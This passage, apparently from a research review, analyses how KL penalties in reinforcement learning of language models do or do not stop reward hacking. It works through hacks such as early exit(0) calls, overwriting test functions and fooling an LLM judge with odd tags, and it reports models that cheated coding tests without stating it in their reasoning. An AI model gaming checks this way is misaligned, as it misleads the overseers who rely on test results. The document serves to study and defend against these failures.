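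To compare two responses, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio, in which Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If both responses earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 for any β, and the odds between them are the same as in the reference model. If the reference model writes one hack for every hundred correct answers to a prompt, the optimal policy does too, whether the penalty is strong or weak.

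*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A pass from the checker is equally strong evidence for a hack and for a correct answer, so it cannot change the odds between them. Li and colleagues describe training at this optimum as a filter. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model's distribution with the rejected responses removed. A developer could get the same distribution without training, by sampling from the reference model until the checker accepted a response.

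### Two prompts and one hack

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the reference model hacks on 0.1% of its attempts at each of two prompts, one easy and one hard. It answers the easy prompt correctly 10% of the time and the hard prompt 0.01% of the time.

With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. On the easy prompt, the resulting weights are about 2,203 for correct answers, 22 for hacks and 0.9 for rejected responses, so hacks make up 1% of the total. On the hard prompt, the weights are 2.2, 22 and 1.0, and hacks make up 87%.

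| Policy | Easy prompt: correct | Easy prompt: hack | Hard prompt: correct | Hard prompt: hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 45% | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 9% | 87% |
| Optimum, β = 0.001 | 99% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

Raising β to 0.5 keeps hacking on the hard prompt below 1%, but the model then fails the easy prompt more than half the time. No value of β makes correct answers more common than hacks on the hard prompt, because the reference model writes ten hacks for every correct answer to that prompt.

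Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.001 changes very little in this example, because a penalty of 0.1 was already too weak to stop the hack. The cut matters more for rarer hacks. If the reference model hacks once in a million attempts and the checker accepts nothing else, the optimal policy hacks about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and nearly always at β = 0.001.

A rise in the overall hack rate doesn't by itself show that training favours hacks over correct answers. Across the two prompts together, hacks make up 2% of the accepted responses before training and 45% at the optimum for β = 0.1, although the odds of a hack against a correct answer have not changed on either prompt. The share rises because the hard prompt supplies almost none of the accepted responses before training and about half of them afterwards. Li and colleagues calculated a smaller rise of this kind, 5.7 percentage points, in their own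 set-up, and therefore measured hacking prompt by prompt.

The formula describes the best possible policy, but training may not reach it, partly because an update for one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on others. If the checker accepts every correct answer, correct answers are at least as common under that policy as under the reference model. Yet they became much rarer in the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, where equal odds would have kept them as common as the hacks.

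### How strong the penalty has to be

If a policy moves entirely to a hack that had a prior probability of 0.1%, the hack becomes 1,000 times as probable, and the KL divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.007, compared with a reward of 1. DeepSeek used this coefficient for R1-Zero, and GX-Chen and colleagues call it a common choice.

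The penalty equals the reward when β is 1/6.9, or about 0.145. At that value, the optimal policy hacks on roughly half its attempts at the hard prompt. The hack stays rare if β is well above this threshold and becomes the usual response if β is well below it. For a hack with prior probability p, the threshold is about 1/ln(1/p), so it falls slowly as the hack gets rarer, to about 0.072 for a hack that appears once in a million attempts.

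GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for any two responses with different rewards. They tested it on a toy problem where a common response earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earned 1. The formula predicted that the optimal policy would produce the rarer response more often than the common one once β fell below about 0.132. The trained policy did so at β = 0.10 but not at 0.15.

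The same threshold applies to correct answers. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, the reward for it exceeds the KL penalty only when β falls below about 0.11. The hack on the hard prompt is ten times as common, so it becomes worthwhile at a higher β. A developer who weakens the penalty so that the model can learn to solve harder problems therefore also allows it to learn any hack that is easier to find than the solution.

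Since the reward cannot exceed 1, the optimum never moves more than 1/β nats from the reference model. At β = 0.1 that is 10 nats, enough for the policy to always show a behaviour the reference model shows once in 22,000 attempts. At β = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, enough for a behaviour with a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. A penalty that small rules out practically no hack a model could produce. Whether the policy adopts one then depends on whether training samples it and how updates spread it.

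So we need to know how strong a developer's KL penalty was, not just that there was one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of training with a checker that makes random mistakes. Without a penalty, the policy ends up entirely good or entirely bad, depending on whether the checker does better than chance. With any positive penalty coefficient β, it settles at a mixture of the two, but as β shrinks, that mixture can get arbitrarily close to entirely bad.

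Weak penalties also make the optimum sensitive to small differences in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as probable as an equally likely rival. The equal-odds result therefore holds only when rewards are exactly equal. At β = 0.001, deducting 0.01 from the reward for every hack would turn the ten-to-one odds in favour of the hack on the hard prompt into about 2,200 to one against it, whereas at β = 0.1 it would lower the odds by only about 10%. But if the checker gives a small bonus for short responses and the hack is shorter than an honest solution, the bonus determines the outcome when the penalty is weak.

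### Why values of β are hard to compare

The calculations above use rewards of 0 and 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves the optimum unchanged. Multiplying only one of them changes the optimum, and GRPO does this when it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group but leaves β alone. This has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation.

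GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which is at most 0.5 for pass-or-fail rewards, so a given β is at most half as strong as in the worked example. If one rollout in a group of 16 passes, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the penalty is about a quarter as strong. A threshold of 0.145 on the original scale therefore becomes at least 0.29 under GRPO, and about 0.6 in the one-in-16 case. Because the conversion depends on the pass rate, no single factor converts β from one method to the other.

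GRPO also estimates the penalty token by token. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives the penalty for each token as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. The paper studies a model that is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. It shows that the model can get the reward with a small KL penalty by changing only its final answer, while changing the whole chain of reasoning leads to a much larger penalty. The penalty would likewise favour a hack that adds one line to an otherwise ordinary program.

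There may be a further complication. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in practice have estimated the forward KL divergence, which averages ln[π_ref/π] over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. The forward version charges the policy for giving up responses that the reference model would write, and charges little for taking up new ones. Its optimum is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

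where Λ is the number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded responses still keep their original odds. But at β = 0.5 this optimum hacks on about 46% of its attempts at the hard prompt, compared with 0.7% under the ordinary penalty. A coefficient that looks safe in the textbook formula may therefore be far too small in an implementation that behaves like the forward version.

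### When errors in the reward have no upper limit

A reward of at most 1 limits how much a policy can gain by cheating. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what a KL penalty can do without such a limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper, the reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error.

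The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. It gets a reward above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that gets such a reward once in a thousand responses raises its average reward by more than 1, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.013 nats. A policy that instead gets a reward above a million once in a million responses gains at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats.

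As t increases, the policy's average reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed. They also prove that if the true value is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful in the limit than the reference model, a failure they call catastrophic Goodhart.

They also prove that the optimum's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and the reward varies continuously.

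Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies to RLHF. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. A search found token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the chat model was very unlikely to write them. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had nevertheless found that true quality falls when a policy optimises a learned reward model too hard. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails in practice, because the features that exploit a reward model's errors also make responses worse.

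The catastrophic result does not apply to pass-or-fail rewards, because these never exceed 1 and, as Kwa and colleagues note, a bounded reward prevents this failure. A large increase in the pass rate always requires a substantial KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, an increase of 50 percentage points requires at least 0.5 nats.

The reassuring result does not apply either, because only its assumption of light tails holds. Correctness has an upper limit, the reward takes only two values, and the error depends completely on the true value, since a checker can mistakenly accept only a wrong response. On the hard prompt, weakening the penalty never raises the share of correct answers above 9%. Neither the guarantee nor the catastrophe therefore applies to pass-or-fail training, where the outcome depends on how common hacks were relative to correct answers at the start.

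Some automatic checkers, however, give scores that vary beyond pass or fail. If the reward is proportional to a program's speed, a program that skips the work might score thousands of times as much as one that does it, and an occasional hack could then earn more reward than everything else the model does.

### When the reference model is unsure what people would do

A KL penalty also depends on the reference model being a good standard to stay close to. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this for models trained to predict human text. Such a model has to assign some probability to behaviour that people would never show, because its data can't rule everything out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability.

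In the simplest case, people never take some action, but the reference model and the policy both take it 1% of the time. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then zero, but its divergence from people is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter programs. Any program that predicts human behaviour well can be modified by adding a clause that switches to maximising reward after some event that has never happened before. The modified program makes the same predictions about all the data so far, so the data cannot lower its weight relative to the original. If the clause adds Δ bits, the predictor gives the modified program at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. A policy that follows the modified program therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor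 of at most about Δ bits. For a clause of 10 bits that is 6.9 nats, the same as for a hack with a probability of 0.1%. The limit does not grow with the length of the episode, and it holds however well-behaved the people in the data were.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral itself played the student, and the reward was a sentiment score between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty on each token. Once the policy had found a rewarding strategy, the penalty was "swamped and ignored", and when they raised it enough to prevent that, the policy learned nothing. They then set a hard limit on the KL divergence, of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

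With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply was scored as neutral and earned 0.5, so silence on both sides brought in a steady reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start of the conversation, because after a few silent turns Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy followed the same strategy less completely. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

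A total KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a model to adopt a behaviour that the reference model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so Mixtral was probably more likely to produce this behaviour than its training data was to contain it. When conversations were longer but had the same total KL limit, empty replies were at least as common, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence of an episode rather than the average per token.

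Pass-or-fail training meets the theorem's requirement that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but language models only approximate the ideal Bayesian prediction that the theorem also assumes. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy with a small KL penalty exists, but not that training will find it. The result is a warning only if near-perfect reward requires bad behaviour. That is close to true on the hard prompt, where honest attempts almost never pass, but false on the easy one, where a model can earn nearly full reward by solving the problem.

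The Mixtral experiment also differs from RLVR in its reward schedule. The teacher received a new reward at every turn but incurred the penalty for switching strategy only once, which helps explain why a fixed penalty could not offset the accumulated rewards. A checker that gives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode provides only one reward to weigh against the penalty. Still, the mechanism is relevant to blatant hacks, many of which are simple. A model that has barely seen training environments like its own may well assign a one-line early exit a higher probability than any human programmer would.

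Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. A model that stays close to this reference would be guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people the reference imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

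### Distance in tokens and distance in states

A KL penalty usually compares the trained model's choices of action, such as the next token, with the reference model's, averaged over the situations the trained model encounters. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that the penalty should instead compare how often each model reaches each state of its environment.

In one of their examples, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. The reward counts the cost of insulin too heavily, so the policy learns to give slightly less each time. Its doses look much like the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

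They prove that this can happen with a wide class of action-based penalties, however a developer scales them. In their proof's environment, the agent has a small chance at each step of moving permanently from a good state to a bad one. Doubling that chance hardly changes the agent's actions on average, but it can raise the share of time spent in the bad state from half to about two-thirds. If the flawed reward favours the bad state, the changed policy scores better even after the penalty.

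They recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence over states and actions, which grows much faster when a policy does things the reference policy rarely does. They prove that if a policy's gain in measured reward exceeds a penalty based on this divergence, its true performance is better than the reference policy's. The required strength of the penalty depends on how well the measured and true rewards correlate under the reference policy. In the insulin simulator, the reference policy had a true score of −72,600, and training with no penalty lowered the score to −599,000. The best action-based KL penalty gave −73,400, and the best penalty on states and actions gave −47,600.

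This objection to KL largely disappears for a single written response, where the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the total KL divergence is then the same whether one compares tokens or states. The objection therefore does not affect a model that writes one solution to a mathematics problem, whether the reward is pass-or-fail or graded.

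Laidlaw and colleagues' objection may matter for agents, as they expected when they wrote about tool use and long conversations. Many sequences of commands can leave a test file in the same altered state, so the condition that only one path leads to each state fails. Averaging over steps also makes the divergence from a single decisive action look small. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens and one command in them adds 6.9 nats, that command raises the average by only about 0.003 nats per token. On this point, the objection is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' advice to watch the total.

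Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee holds for pass-or-fail rewards, but a policy can meet it and still cheat in most of its responses. They count a policy as reward hacking only if its true performance falls below the reference policy's. On the hard prompt, the optimum at β = 0.1 cheats in 87% of its responses, but it isn't reward hacking by that definition because it also raises correct answers from 0.01% to 9%. The χ² penalty doesn't fix this. At the strength their theorem calls for, moving entirely to the hack adds slightly more penalty than reward, but making hacks and correct answers more common by the same factor still adds more reward than penalty. The best policy then passes every time, and 91% of its responses are hacks.

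## Was the KL penalty dropped, and does restoring it stop the hacks?

Some open training recipes dropped the KL penalty in 2025. Others kept it, but DeepSeek's penalty was far too small to prevent a hack. When researchers added a small penalty to training on coding tests, models still learned to cheat. A penalty did prevent a collapse in one experiment where a language model graded the answers, so it can help with some graders.

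### Which recipes kept the penalty

Published accounts of current practice disagree. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that recent work on verifiable rewards has generally removed the penalty. In a June 2026 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom write that most open frontier recipes include a KL penalty or a term that is essentially the same. Each account rests on a few examples:

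| Recipe | KL penalty |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Kept |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Kept, with β = 0.001 |
| DAPO (2025) | Off by default |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Dropped |
| Olmo (2025) | Dropped |
| Kimi (2025) | Kept |

OpenAI added the KL penalty to InstructGPT to limit over-optimization of the reward model. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed it to let the model move further from its starting point, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Ackermann and colleagues add that a penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Another reason to keep the penalty, according to Golechha and colleagues, is that it helps the model's writing stay legible.

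DAPO, an open recipe, and Dr. GRPO both modify GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's normalization terms, including the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the same KL coefficient β has a stronger effect under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. Coefficients would therefore be hard to compare even if every team published theirs.

Dropping the penalty makes some sense when a program does the grading. A reward model is trained on responses from an early version of the policy, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from those responses. A program that compares answers isn't trained on examples, so a developer might expect it to stay reliable however far the policy moves. But a bug that passes code that exits early is present from the first training step, and a policy that moves further is more likely to find it.

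The published dates don't show that hacking began after developers dropped the penalty. The DAPO paper appeared in March 2025 and the GLM-4.5 report in August. By then Anthropic had already described special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI published its account of early exits and skipped tests in the same month as DAPO. Frontier laboratories might have dropped the penalty earlier without saying so. Early published work on RLHF and on Anthropic's constitutional AI included one, but UK AISI notes that the laboratories have not disclosed whether they still use it. Outsiders don't know whether the models with the best-documented hacks were trained with a penalty, or how strong it was.

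### Penalties and reward models

The standard measurements of what a penalty does come from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used most of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which was not used in that training.

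The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the following formula fits the reinforcement learning runs well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks. By this formula, the score falls back to its starting value at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

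Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In one set, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it affected true quality much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance without raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

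A KL penalty that only has the same effect as early stopping is still useful, because developers can't see the gold score in real training and so don't know when to stop. The penalty limits in advance how far the policy moves from its starting point. But it wouldn't make the policy's responses at that distance any better.

Ackermann and colleagues found a larger benefit from the KL penalty. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare its responses with reference answers. The model won 26.3% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 44.2% after training without a penalty, and 52.8% after training with one. They tuned the penalty strength and stopped runs early based on the win rate during training. Runs without a penalty could also stop early, so the penalty probably did more than end training sooner.

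How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Given M human comparisons and a limit of K nats, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

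σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second term in the minimum is about 12.2, so allowing the policy to move more than 12.2 nats cannot raise the limit on true reward. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a curve of this shape fitted the results closely.

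No such budget exists for a faulty test suite. Its errors do not come from a shortage of comparisons, so collecting more would not make a given KL distance safer. Even a short distance may not be safe. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. An example is learning to add one line that ends a program early.

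*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that staying close to a reference model can even make hacking worse. The team first trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO has its own coefficient, β, and a larger value holds the model closer to its reference. The team used three values of β, then trained each resulting model against the average score of three small reward models while measuring its true accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Their measure of cumulative hacking damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

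This is weak evidence. The KL coefficient in the second stage also rose with β, so the design can't separate the effects of earlier and later anchoring. The paper gives no error bars or repeated runs, and three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The damage measure is also unstable because it divides each reward by its starting value. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between the two rewards swung to about minus 3 million, which didn't count because the measure ignores negative gaps.

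The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the model's responses less varied, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the entropy of the responses, which measures their variety, was nearly the same at all three values of β (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in their appendix concludes that entropy rises with β, which contradicts their argument. The experiment is a reason not to assume that more anchoring always helps, but it doesn't establish that anchoring does harm.

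### Penalties and coding tests

UK AISI ran the most direct test of restoring the penalty. Golechha and colleagues trained two open 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Qwen 2.5, on coding problems chosen because the model solved them in fewer than 2% of attempts. The system prompt described three ways to cheat the tests that Anthropic had found in its production training, and asked the model not to use them. The team trained with DAPO's objective, both without a KL penalty and with one at β = 0.02, and kept everything else the same. They ran three random seeds for Olmo 3 and one for Qwen 2.5.

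The models learned to hack with and without the KL penalty. The penalty was strong enough to keep their written reasoning close to the reference model's, and models trained with it more often hacked without saying so.

A penalty this small could hardly have prevented the hacking. Suppose a model that has read about the hacks tries one of them in 1% of its first attempts. Switching to that hack entirely would mean a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a penalty of about 0.09, while a successful hack earned a reward of 4. Honest solutions rarely succeeded on problems this hard. The experiment therefore shows that adding a KL penalty isn't always enough to stop the hacking, but not what a much stronger penalty would do.

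Wong, Engels and Nanda also kept a KL penalty, with β = 0.001, in every run of the Qwen3-4B experiments on overwriting a test function in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. All ten runs on the standard problems without a monitor still ended in hacking. For a hack as rare as this one was at the start, a penalty that small could offset less than half a percent of the reward gained by switching to it entirely.

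Wong and colleagues changed the outcome without changing the penalty. When they replaced some of the problems with easier ones, which raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking. Extending these runs from 400 to 800 steps made only minor differences, so the easier problems don't seem to have merely delayed the hacking. More frequent honest successes probably protected the remaining runs, since the penalty was too weak to have done so. This is also what one would expect if the penalty leaves the odds between equally rewarded responses unchanged.

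To find out how much penalty is enough, researchers would have to vary β widely, keep everything else fixed, and measure hacking against a faulty checker. No one seems to have published a clean result of this kind. The closest is the set of 325 runs by Deng and colleagues, who used β = 0.001 by default and 0.01 in a variant. They don't separately report how the stronger penalty affected when hacking began, though they plan to release the data. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* also describes coding runs without a penalty and with β = 0.01. But the runs with a penalty started from differently trained models and sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, and either change could explain a difference in hacking.

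Even a complete comparison of 0.001 with 0.01 would test only weak penalties. Under GRPO, the threshold for a hack this rare is nearly 300 times the value Wong and colleagues used. A penalty that strong would also hold back rare correct answers, so an informative experiment would have to measure honest accuracy on hard problems as well as the hacking rate.

### When a language model is the grader

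A KL penalty was much more effective in an experiment with a different kind of grader. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with no penalty, with a KL penalty, or with gradient regularization, a technique they adapted from supervised learning. A rule checked the final answer in half of the experiments, and in the other half a language model with 1.5 billion parameters scored the response from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

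| Grader and size of trained model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% under the language-model judge. The team saw unpenalised models fool the judge by writing excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which a human reader would notice at once. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. The paper reports three seeds only for the smaller model, so each result may come from a single run, but the difference between them is very large.

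The rows for the rule-based grader suggest why some developers dropped the penalty. With that grader, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points, well beyond the variation between seeds, and made almost no difference to the larger model's. A team that trusted its rules would see the lost accuracy and no benefit from the penalty.

A penalty may have worked against this judge and failed against the coding tests because the starting conditions were very different. The larger model could already solve more than a third of the mathematics problems, and nobody had told it how to fool the judge. In the UK AISI runs, the models almost never solved the problems and had read a description of the hacks.

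How the checker assigns scores may also matter. A test suite that passes a hack usually gives it the same reward as a correct solution, and then a penalty cannot favour the correct one. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 may give some correct answers a 4 and a string of odd tags a 5. Without a penalty, training would then favour the tags even if correct answers were far more common at the start. A penalty can reverse that, because the tags' small advantage in score has to outweigh the penalty for writing something the reference model would hardly ever write. Ackermann and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for both results.

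Gradient regularization subtracts from the objective a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient, the vector that indicates how the expected reward changes as the model's weights change. This steers training toward flat regions, where small weight changes make little difference to the reward, rather than holding the policy near its starting point. The reasoning is that true quality should change gradually between similar responses, so a reward that jumps when a response changes slightly is probably wrong. In the experiments with the language-model judge and no penalty, the gradient grew sharply at about the time hacking began. Gradient regularization did better than a KL penalty in all four rows of the table.

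Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the KL penalty but regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy. In a summarization task with a learned reward model, this raised a model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed KL coefficient did as well. They attribute the improvement to flatter solutions, because the gradient shrank when they trained long enough between resets.

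Resetting the reference model to the current policy after each round of training could be risky with a faulty checker, because it weakens the KL penalty. If training reaches the optimum in every round, i rounds with a penalty coefficient of β give the same result as a single round with β/i. On the hard prompt in the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.5 kept the hack below 1% of responses. Five rounds at 0.5 would be equivalent to one round at 0.1, where the optimal policy hacks 87% of the time. A developer who reports the coefficient but not the number of resets can therefore make the penalty look much stronger than it is.

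Gradient regularization has a different weakness that could matter for blatant hacks. It targets sharp peaks in the reward, and an early exit may not produce one. If `exit(0)` passes every test whatever code surrounds it, a policy that always uses it gets the same reward on every rollout. The gradient there is zero, so the method applies no penalty. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could cause reward hacking where a wrong answer sits in a flat region of the reward, although they did not encounter this in their experiments.

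## Why are a checker's fixed errors exploited when random errors are not?

If a test suite passes code that calls `exit(0)`, it will do so every time, and training can reinforce the call until nearly every response contains it. A checker that passed wrong answers at random could make just as many mistakes, but it would give the model no particular behavior to repeat. Experiments on small tasks support this and also show that a checker's overall error rate poorly predicts the damage, because a gap that few responses trigger at the start can eventually account for almost every reward.

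### Random errors shrink the signal

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a checker's error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on something in the prompt or response, as when a checker accepts any response that contains a certain word. Random errors occur at a constant rate during training, while the rate of systematic errors can rise or fall as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

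Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong responses (its false-positive rate) and rejects 20% of correct ones (its false-negative rate), both at random. A correct response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap between them, which would be 1 with a perfect checker, is

1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate) = 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6

This quantity is called Youden's index, or J, and its sign determines the direction of learning in the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?*. While J is positive, correct responses receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so the typical update still favours correct responses. Learning is slower, and in the simplest version of the model, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

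Random errors slow learning most on hard prompts, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the checker rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 20% of wrong ones. On a prompt that the model gets right half the time, these errors reduce the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong responses from 2 to 1.2. On a prompt it gets right 10% of the time, the difference falls from 3.3 to about 1.4, because wrong responses make up most of those the checker accepts and increase the standard deviation.

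The paper tested its model by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty and with some test results flipped at random. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Each result below is an average over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
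| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was clearly positive, hardly changed when it was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when it was slightly negative. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation may also explain this, since at the starting accuracy and with large groups, the difference in advantage would be about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives.

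### How much random error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and found that random errors in the test results lowered scores only slightly. Their main experiment reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts with some probability. A reversal gives each rollout the opposite advantage, so with a 20% chance of reversal the average advantage is 0.6 times the clean one. The average test score stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. There were only 90 validation problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise allows a loss of 2.9 points.

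Reversing individual rollouts at a rate of 10% lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, while reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 0.883. Reversing one rollout can put a wrong response above a correct one in the same group, which changes the ranking that GRPO learns from. Plesner and colleagues used only two training runs for the comparison with individual rollouts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, and caution that their controlled experiments do not cover a checker's persistent blind spots.

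Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested much higher error rates by flipping the rewards for a share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without flips. A model that can't identify the flipped questions would pass 60% of the time by always answering correctly and 40% of the time by always answering wrongly, so correct answers are still rewarded more often. With 50% flipped, correct and wrong answers were rewarded equally often, and the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4, so the formula doesn't fully explain the results.

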